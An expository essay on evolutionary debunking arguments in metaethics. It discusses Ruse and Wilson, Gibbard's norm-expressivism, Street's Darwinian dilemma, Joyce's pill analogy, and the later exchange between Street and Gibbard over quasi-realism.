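Even if the inhibition is real, a man who does not desire his sister need not think it wrong for other people to desire theirs. Ruse and Wilson assumed that the lack of desire had led to the moral judgment. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found some support for this in 2003. The longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex in childhood, the more strongly they condemned incest between other siblings, even when their own sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. This is good evidence that evolution influenced one moral judgment, but much weaker evidence that it influenced judgments about promises, fairness or duties to strangers. Ruse and Wilson admitted that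 morality covers much more than incest.

### The argument from redundancy

From this biology Ruse and Wilson concluded that "there can be no genuinely objective external ethical premises". The first of their two arguments was that objective morality is redundant, because we would think about right and wrong the same way "even if external ethical premises did not exist". Harman had explained our moral observations by a moral sensibility, and Ruse and Wilson explained that sensibility by natural selection.

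Ruse compared moral beliefs with the messages that bereaved parents received through Ouija boards during the First World War. A mother might read that her dead son was in a better place and that she should not worry. Once we understand that the parents were projecting their wishes, we have fully explained the messages and need not ask what justifies them. Ruse thought ethics was similar, except that nearly everyone shares the illusion. This is why we do not ordinarily call the belief that we should love little children an illusion, though we would use the word for someone's belief that he must be kind to cabbages on Fridays.

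The analogy is persuasive partly because we already doubt that the dead send messages. Suppose instead that a soldier is missing and his mother believes he is alive because she cannot bear to think otherwise. She would believe it even if he were dead, so she does not know he is alive, but he may be alive in a prison camp.

Robert Nozick had replied to sociobiology in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) by comparing moral knowledge with perception. Our eyes evolved because they were useful, but the apple we see with them is real. Ruse had made much the same argument in 1979, but in 1986 he answered it with a thought experiment about two worlds that are identical except that God wants us to care for the sick in one and is indifferent in the other. People in both worlds would evolve to think that they ought to care for the sick. Ruse thought we could deny this only by supposing that something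 beyond the reach of science had guided evolution. Seeing an apple is different, because nobody would see the apple if it weren't there.

Ruse's two worlds may not both be possible. As Sturgeon had pointed out, two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If neglecting the sick is wrong because they suffer, it is wrong in every world where they suffer in the same way. Ruse avoided this difficulty by making God's will the only difference between the worlds, but he also meant the argument to apply to Platonists and followers of Moore. They generally hold that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so they would reject the second world as impossible.

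Ruse could restate the argument without comparing the two worlds. We do not know in advance whether there are any objective moral facts, and we can ask whether we would have evolved the same beliefs if it turned out that there were none. A realist who says only that moral truths are necessary has not explained how our ancestors came to believe them. Ruse thought that natural selection also inclines us to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, but that belief presumably helped our ancestors because it is true. He explained moral beliefs only by the benefits of cooperation.

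The restated argument may show that we lack evidence for moral facts, but Ruse wanted to show that there are none. In *Debunking morality*, Lillehammer (2003) accepts that you do not know something if you would believe it whether or not it was true, but it does not follow that the belief is false. Ruse therefore needs another principle. Lillehammer takes him to assume that we have reason to believe in moral truths only if they help explain our moral beliefs. Even with this principle, the argument shows only that we have no reason to believe in objective moral truths, which would be a serious result but is weaker than the claim that there can be none.

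Ruse tried to reach the stronger conclusion by arguing that a redundant objective morality is a contradiction. He reasoned that if God wants us to love our neighbours, it must matter to us that God wants it. But something can make a belief true without being needed to explain why we hold it. God's will could make it right to love your neighbour even if you would have thought it right anyway, which would be strange but not contradictory.

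### The argument from contingency

The second argument is that evolution could have given us a very different morality. When termites moult, they lose parasites they need for digestion, so they have to eat each other's faeces. Ruse suggested that if humans had evolved similarly, our highest moral duties would have been very strange. Ruse and Wilson imagined an intelligent species that approved of cannibalism, incest and killing one's parents. They asked why our own evolution should have led us to external moral truths, if there were any, and remarked that "perhaps cannibalism is obligatory".

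This adds a sceptical conclusion to Darwin's hive-bee example. In Lillehammer's terms, it raises the contingency challenge, while the redundancy argument raises the inflexibility challenge.

The termites are a weak example, because Cobbe's distinction between moral principles and their application also answers it. A termite-person who had to eat faeces to survive could share our principles about preserving life. Ruse foresaw that a follower of Immanuel Kant might say this. Kant held that morality binds all rational beings, whatever their nature. In reply, Ruse described creatures who think it their duty to hate one another but cooperate because each knows that the others hate him too. He later called this the Dulles system, after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state who hated the communists, knew they hated him, and found ways to get along with them.

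Ruse's own biological claims make it hard to see how such creatures could evolve. Kin selection favours helping close relatives, and he argued that human children need so much care that parents need a sense of duty as well as love. If everyone had a duty to hate everyone, including their own children, the species would probably not last long. If they exempted their families, their morality would differ from ours mainly in its duties toward outsiders.

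The more likely alternatives to our morality may therefore be less dramatic than Ruse's examples, but they are still a problem for realists. Ruse thought evolution had made us feel stronger obligations to our own children than to an unknown child in Ethiopia, and he doubted that most people really believe they owe both the same. A species with a slightly different history might have cared more about strangers, or less. A realist has to explain how we could know which species had the right balance.

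Ruse also thought it absurd that we might all believe we should love our neighbours when we really ought to hate them. A determined realist could accept this possibility, since people can be badly wrong about other subjects. If it seems absurd, this may be because moral truth depends partly on us. Lillehammer argues that some moral truths are *response-dependent*, meaning that they depend on what people would judge in good conditions, such as being well informed and having coherent beliefs. He thinks it makes no sense to say that Jones has an obligation not to insult Smith behind his back if nobody could recognise this obligation even in the best conditions.

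If some moral judgments are true in this way, neither argument shows that they are false. Jones can have his obligation even if a biologist's account of cooperation never mentions moral facts, as in Harman's comparison with colour. But anyone who gives this reply must give up moral realism about these judgments and allow that intelligent termites could have different moral truths from ours. Ruse and Wilson could accept much of this, since they held that each species has its own ethical code.

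### Can biology also tell us what to do?

Besides debunking objective morality, Ruse and Wilson hoped to turn moral philosophy into an applied science, in which knowledge of the brain and its evolution would lead to "generally accepted rules of conduct". They rejected what they called the absolute distinction between "is" and "ought". But in his own papers Ruse accepted Hume's distinction. In *Evolution and Morality* he said that he was making an "end run" around it. He was using facts to explain why people wrongly believe that moral claims have an objective basis, which doesn't require deriving any moral claim from facts. In 2017 Ruse listed Wilson among those who deny or play down the distinction and himself among those who accept it.

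In their joint paper, Ruse and Wilson conceded that "is" and "ought" differ in meaning, and that explaining an altruistic feeling does not automatically tell us to act on it. But they proposed that people drawing up moral codes should consider how deeply rooted a tendency is and whether it is still adaptive. Hume could have agreed, because facts matter to anyone who already has some moral aims. But facts do not supply those aims. Ruse and Wilson warned that our instincts favour short-term benefits, such as those of cutting down forests, and could leave later generations to starve. This is a good reason to restrain the instincts only if we ought to care about later generations. *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science?*, Duff's (1988) reply in the same journal, turned their title into a question. The answer seems to be no for the constructive half of their project, unless the scientists bring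 some moral premises of their own.

### Living with the illusion

Ruse thought that morality works only if people believe it is objective. If we regarded kindness to children as a preference, like a taste for spinach, he argued, we would ignore it whenever it was inconvenient. The belief also helps to enforce cooperation, because telling you that it is right to help me has more force than saying that I want your help. Ruse gave little evidence that people need this belief, rather than just strong feelings and a fear of punishment. But his claim explains why selection might have favoured the belief even if it was false.

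Ruse did not expect people who accepted his theory to stop behaving morally, although that seems to be a danger. Ruse and Wilson pointed out that the epigenetic rules belong to the whole species, so individuals cannot simply choose their own code. Ruse later gave the example of Raskolnikov, the student in *Crime and Punishment* who murders for gain and eventually confesses. He also cited Hume, who found his own sceptical doubts ridiculous after dinner and a game of backgammon. Ruse thought we can see that morality has no foundation when we reflect on it philosophically, but our biology makes us keep treating it as objective the rest of the time.

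If believing that morality is objective helps to make us moral, losing the belief should make us at least slightly less so. If we cannot lose it, people who accept Ruse's theory will go on believing something they have judged false. Yet Ruse and Wilson predicted that moral agreements would become sounder as people came to understand how the illusion arises.

Ruse was also unclear about how much of morality is an illusion. Lillehammer quotes him as saying in *Taking Darwin Seriously* that the illusion "lies not in the morality itself, but in its sense of objectivity". Someone who thinks they owe friendship to cabbages is mistaken about what is right, but someone who thinks that rightness is independent of human responses may be mistaken only about what kind of thing it is, and their ordinary moral judgments could still be true. An error theory requires the claim to objectivity to be part of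 what moral judgments mean. Ruse later said that it was, but Lillehammer doubts that everyone who understands moral concepts has to make this mistake.

Richard Joyce defended Ruse in "Darwinian Ethics and Error" (2000). He argued that if natural selection gave us the tendency to think of some acts as morally required, this supports an error theory better than it supports any attempt to justify morality by evolution. He also thought the naturalistic fallacy was a distraction in this debate. But while Ruse thought we cannot help believing in objective morality, Joyce suggested that we might stop believing in it and still find moral talk useful.

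Three years later, Lillehammer allowed that evolution could help an error theorist in a more limited way. If someone showed on other grounds that moral judgments are false, evolution could explain why people everywhere came to make them. Mackie had argued in that order, first giving his reasons for denying objective values and then explaining why people believe in them.

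## Gibbard in 1990 and the arguments of Street and Joyce in 2006

Allan Gibbard, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, started from much the same biology as Ruse and Wilson but did not think it made morality an illusion. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists a 1982 paper of his on the subject, "Human Evolution and the Sense of Justice". His full account, *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), combines an evolutionary story about moral judgment with a theory of what moral judgments mean.

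### Norms, guilt and anger

Gibbard began with the word "rational", which he used broadly for whatever makes sense to do, think or feel. It can be rational to carry an umbrella, and also to be angry at an insult. His theory, *norm-expressivism*, holds that to call something rational is to express your acceptance of norms that permit it. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, quotes Gibbard's view that to call something rational "is not to state a matter of fact ...". As Eriksson (1995) notes in a Swedish review of the book, you express your acceptance of the norms rather than report it. If you say "I accept norms that permit anger", you are reporting something about yourself, and the report is false if you are lying, whereas "Anger makes sense here" is not about you.

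Gibbard then analysed moral wrongness in terms of feelings. Roughly, an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for other people to be angry with them. When you say that it is wrong to burn a cat, you express that you accept norms that call for guilt in whoever does it and anger in everyone else. Gibbard refined this to allow for excuses. Someone crazed with grief may do wrong without deserving blame, so the test is whether guilt and anger would make sense if a person in a normal state of mind had done the same thing.

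This analysis would be circular if guilt were just the feeling of having done wrong. Gibbard therefore tried to identify guilt by what it does. Anger threatens the offender, and guilt moves the offender to make amends, which calms the anger.

Harman's moderate nihilism was similar in outline, but ordinary reasoning was hard to explain on such theories. Suppose someone argues that it is wrong to kill, that if it is wrong to kill then it is wrong to pay someone to kill, and that it is therefore wrong to pay someone to kill. You can accept the "if" sentence without condemning killing, so "wrong" can't express condemnation of killing there. But if the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

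Gibbard's solution was to treat a normative judgment as ruling out combinations of possible facts and possible systems of norms. This example has four kinds of combination: both acts are wrong, only killing is wrong, only paying is wrong, or neither is. The first premise rules out the last two kinds. The "if" sentence rules out the kind in which only killing is wrong. Only combinations in which both acts are wrong are left, so the conclusion follows.

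Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that this works, but points out that it would work equally well if moral judgments described facts. Gibbard's case against moral facts therefore needs other support, much of which comes from his account of how normative judgment evolved.

### How norms coordinate people

Many animals adjust their behaviour to one another, but only humans can talk about situations that are not in front of them. Gibbard thought that people use this ability to work out together "what to do, what to think, and how to feel". They press each other to agree and to be consistent. The norms they come to accept then influence what they do and feel when such a situation arises. Gibbard called this influence *normative governance*.

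Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being *in the grip* of one. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, many volunteers followed instructions to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. He suggested that these volunteers accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of norms about cooperating with those in charge. Jonathan Birch, in an abstract for the conference *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), says that for Gibbard accepting a norm depends on language and is uniquely human, whereas a dog can be in the grip of one. Birch thinks being in the grip of a norm covers many different things, from bare urges to sophisticated ways of guiding action.

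An invented example shows what people could gain by discussing norms. Two hunters have ten units of meat to divide, and each claims a share. If the claims add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise they fight and the meat spoils. Suppose both expect a division of seven and three. The hunter expecting three would get nothing by claiming four, because the claims would add up to eleven, and would get less by claiming two. The other hunter has no reason to change either, so this division is stable. The same is true of all nine whole-unit divisions that give both hunters something, including five and five. But if one hunter expects five and the other expects six, their claims add up to eleven and neither gets any meat.

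Suppose their band has discussed such cases and come to accept that hunters should share equally. Each hunter then expects the other to claim five units, and both eat. Their feelings must also match, because a hunter who is angry at getting only five will quarrel with a partner who sees nothing to feel guilty about. A norm that gave seven units to whoever threw the spear would prevent fights just as well if everyone accepted it.

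Gibbard proposed that natural selection favoured the capacity to discuss and accept norms because it helped people coordinate. People who could reach agreement, and then act and feel as they had agreed, would have had fewer harmful fights and more partners. According to Baggett's *Summary of John Hare's God's Call (Part 8)*, the philosopher John Hare describes this process as beneficent, because it brings people goods they can get only through coordination, but not benevolent, because it is not a person.

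This account is plausible but speculative, as Gibbard admitted. Sinnott-Armstrong also doubts that accepting a norm always affects behaviour. After discussing tax evasion, a man may conclude that he is morally required to report his betting income but have no motivation to do so because he is sure nobody will catch him. If Gibbard says that the man does not really accept the norm, he seems to misdescribe the man. If he says that people can accept norms that don't motivate them, his theory loses the link with action that distinguishes it from its rivals.

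### Natural representation

In a chapter called "Natural Representation", Gibbard asked which of our judgments have the function of matching their subject matter. Visual judgments clearly do. Our ancestors benefited from eyesight that matched their surroundings, since someone who saw solid ground where there was a river might drown. A biologist explaining why we see rivers has to mention rivers.

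To explain why the hunters accept equal shares, by contrast, the biologist needs facts about meat, the harm fighting does and what other people will agree to, but not the further fact that equal shares are right. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) quotes Gibbard's statement that the biological function of normative judgments "is to govern our actions, beliefs, and emotions". If that is their function, we can explain why people make them without supposing that there are any special normative facts for them to match.

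Like Ruse's redundancy argument, this helps to fill the gap that Harman left, but it did not lead Gibbard to call morality an illusion. He and Ruse disagreed mainly about what moral judgments mean. For Ruse, someone who says that cruelty is wrong is claiming that there is an objective fact, and the claim is untrue if no such fact exists. Gibbard held that the speaker is expressing acceptance of a norm. The lack of a special fact does not make this a mistake, any more than it makes the hunters' agreement a mistake. Gibbard could therefore still condemn cruelty without thinking that he was under an illusion produced by natural selection.

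Ruse could reply that people do think morality is objective. Gibbard agreed that someone who calls an act rational claims more than that they happen to accept a norm. He explained the difference with *higher-order norms*, which are norms about which norms to accept. Suppose you never drink alcohol. If you think other people may reasonably live by a different rule, yours is only a personal commitment. To think that drinking is irrational, you must also accept a norm that requires everyone to accept your rule. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that you might regard this higher-order norm as optional too, and would then need a third norm to back it up, then a fourth, and so on. A realist can avoid the regress by saying that drinking simply is or is not irrational.

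### Could a capacity for coordination track facts?

Gibbard's argument depends on the assumption that if normative judgment evolved to coordinate people, it did not also evolve to match facts. But a single capacity can do both. A honeybee's dance succeeds in getting other bees to fly to food because it matches the food's direction and distance. *The Evolution of Normative Systems* similarly argues that the rules by which an evolved signalling system works specify when its signals are true, so the moral intuitions people express could be true by corresponding to something objective.

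The obvious candidates are natural facts about cooperation, such as which arrangements people will stick to and which will lead to fights. Sterelny and Fraser think that moral thinking evolved partly through selection for tracking such facts, and that evolution therefore neither fully vindicates nor fully debunks morality. This seems right about much of what people need to know to get along, since a hunter who misjudges what others will tolerate suffers for it.

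But Gibbard has a good reply. Two hunters could agree about all these facts, including which nine divisions are stable, and still disagree about whether equal shares are right. If "right" meant "stable", they would have nothing to argue about. This is the open question argument again, and Gibbard continued to rely on something like it. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) says that he, like a non-naturalist, does not define normative terms in naturalistic terms, though he thinks he can say more about their meaning than a non-naturalist can. But as Harman had pointed out, a difference in meaning does not rule out reduction.

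The function of a judgment also doesn't show that the judgment can't be true. Sinnott-Armstrong describes *mixed theories*, on which moral judgments both express a state of mind and state a fact. A mixed theorist could accept Gibbard's whole evolutionary account. The argument about natural representation therefore removes one possible reason for believing in special moral facts, but it does not establish that moral judgments make no claims about such facts. To establish that, Gibbard had to rely on his theory of meaning.

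### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, adopted Gibbard's caution about the science and asked only what would follow if the evolutionary facts were roughly as she supposed. She argued against realism about all reasons for action, including moral ones.

Her premise was that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that we have stronger obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to treat people well if they have treated us well. Street thought that people inherit simpler tendencies rather than ready-made judgments like these. Selection acted on those tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's apparent feeling that a favour calls for a favour, and they later shaped what people judged on reflection. She suggested that if we had evolved more like social insects, we might have thought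 our own survival good only as far as it served the community.

Street then asked realists how this influence is related to the evaluative truths they believe in. A realist who says that there is no relation is like a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The sailor could arrive, but only by luck. Street argued that reasoning does not solve this problem, because we can only test some of our values against others, and selection has influenced those too.

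The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths. Street called this the *tracking account* and argued that it is a poor scientific hypothesis. She preferred the *adaptive link account*, which holds that evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by linking their circumstances to useful responses. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and left more descendants. This explanation does not need independent evaluative truths. It also covers judgments that many people now reject, such as the judgment that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. The tendency to make such judgments is hard to explain on the tracking account.

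Street thought the conclusion that our values are mostly mistaken was too implausible to accept, and that we should therefore give up realism. On her view, things are valuable ultimately because creatures value them, so it is no coincidence that our evolved values are often correct.

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from Selim Berker's seminar at Harvard, argues that Street overlooked the possibility that a third factor might explain both why a judgment was useful and why it is true. For example, caring for children keeps them alive and well, which helps parents leave descendants and may also make the care right. Nozick had suggested this kind of explanation in 1981. Street later objected that it assumes the values in question. Berker replies that we also have to rely on our senses to explain why they are reliable. The two cases still seem different, because we can say what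 happens to animals that fail to see a predator, but not what happens to animals whose values are useful and false.

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. If moral facts are facts about cooperation, the account is much more credible than Street allowed. But the realist then has to explain why those facts are the moral ones, rather than the facts a different species would care about.

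### Joyce's argument from the origin of moral beliefs

Richard Joyce had defended Ruse's error theory in 2000, but in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) he drew a more cautious conclusion from evolution. He asked readers to imagine a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that someone had slipped you this pill, and that it was the only source of your belief, you should stop believing that Napoleon lost until you found evidence. The discovery would take away your justification for the belief without making it false, since Napoleon did lose.

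Joyce argued that natural selection is like the pill. It gave us a tendency to make moral judgments because those judgments strengthened our motivation to cooperate, and it would have done so whether or not any of them were true. He concluded that our moral judgments are unjustified unless we find independent grounds for them. This avoids Ruse's mistake of inferring that there can be no objective moral facts because our moral judgments can be explained without them.

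Joyce recognised that naturalistic reduction offered a reply to his debunking argument. If moral facts were identical with natural facts that helped to shape our moral sense, then the evolutionary explanation would involve moral facts, even if biologists did not call them that. He replied that no natural facts have the authority that people take moral requirements to have, which is to bind us whatever we want. His argument depends heavily on this reply, which assumes a claim about moral concepts that evidence about evolution cannot establish.

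Street and Joyce drew on different precursors. Joyce discussed Darwin, Harman and Ruse, and agreed with Cobbe that an account like Darwin's threatens the authority of conscience. Street's reference list includes none of these four, although she cites Sturgeon's reply to Harman. She relied most on Gibbard, whom she credits with points closely related to her adaptive link account. She added the argument that realists face a choice between two bad options. Joyce added a clear distinction between showing that moral beliefs are unjustified and showing that they are false.

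### The exchange of 2011

In a note to her 2006 paper, Street set aside *quasi-realism*, the view of Gibbard and the British philosopher Simon Blackburn. Quasi-realists begin as expressivists and then try to justify talking about moral truth as realists do. Gibbard had gone far in this direction by 2003. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, discuss his claim to have bridged the gap between expressivism and realism. He was willing to say that kicking dogs for fun is wrong independently of what we think, but he interpreted this as expressing a plan not to kick dogs for fun, even in situations where one would approve of it.

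In "Mind-Independence without the Mystery" (2011), Street argued that quasi-realists cannot say that moral truths are independent of our attitudes without considering whether our evolved judgments are likely to match those truths. Gibbard's own account of evolution seems to imply that any match would be a coincidence. He understood the claim of independence as a moral claim, but this does not remove the question of how we could know such truths.

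Gibbard replied in the same volume, in "How Much Realism?", by distinguishing two kinds of realism. A *vast* realist thinks that normative facts are like any others and that our judgments indicate them, as a thermometer indicates temperature. Gibbard agreed with Street that this view leads to scepticism. A *tempered* realist accepts that some normative facts are independent of us, but denies that we need an explanation of how we track them before we can know them. Gibbard said that his quasi-realism imitated only tempered realism.

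This can look like a rule invented to escape the dilemma, since we expect such an explanation for most other facts that are independent of us. Gibbard's 1990 theory gives him some grounds for it, because if normative judgments do not have the function of matching anything, it is odd to fault them for failing to match. But the more he relies on this defence, the less he seems to mean by calling moral truths independent, and a realist could fairly complain that he has kept only the word "independent".

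In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson offers what he calls a "rather cheap way of establishing realism about value". Clarke-Doane agrees that this sort of realism is easy to establish, but argues that it is less than many realists have wanted. He quotes Gibbard's remark from 2003 that when we decide what to do, we have to think as if some properties included a "conclusive to-be-doneness". If, as Clarke-Doane maintains, we must still decide what to do once we know the moral facts, then Williamson could be right that there are such facts, and Gibbard could still be right that deciding what to do is more than discovering them.
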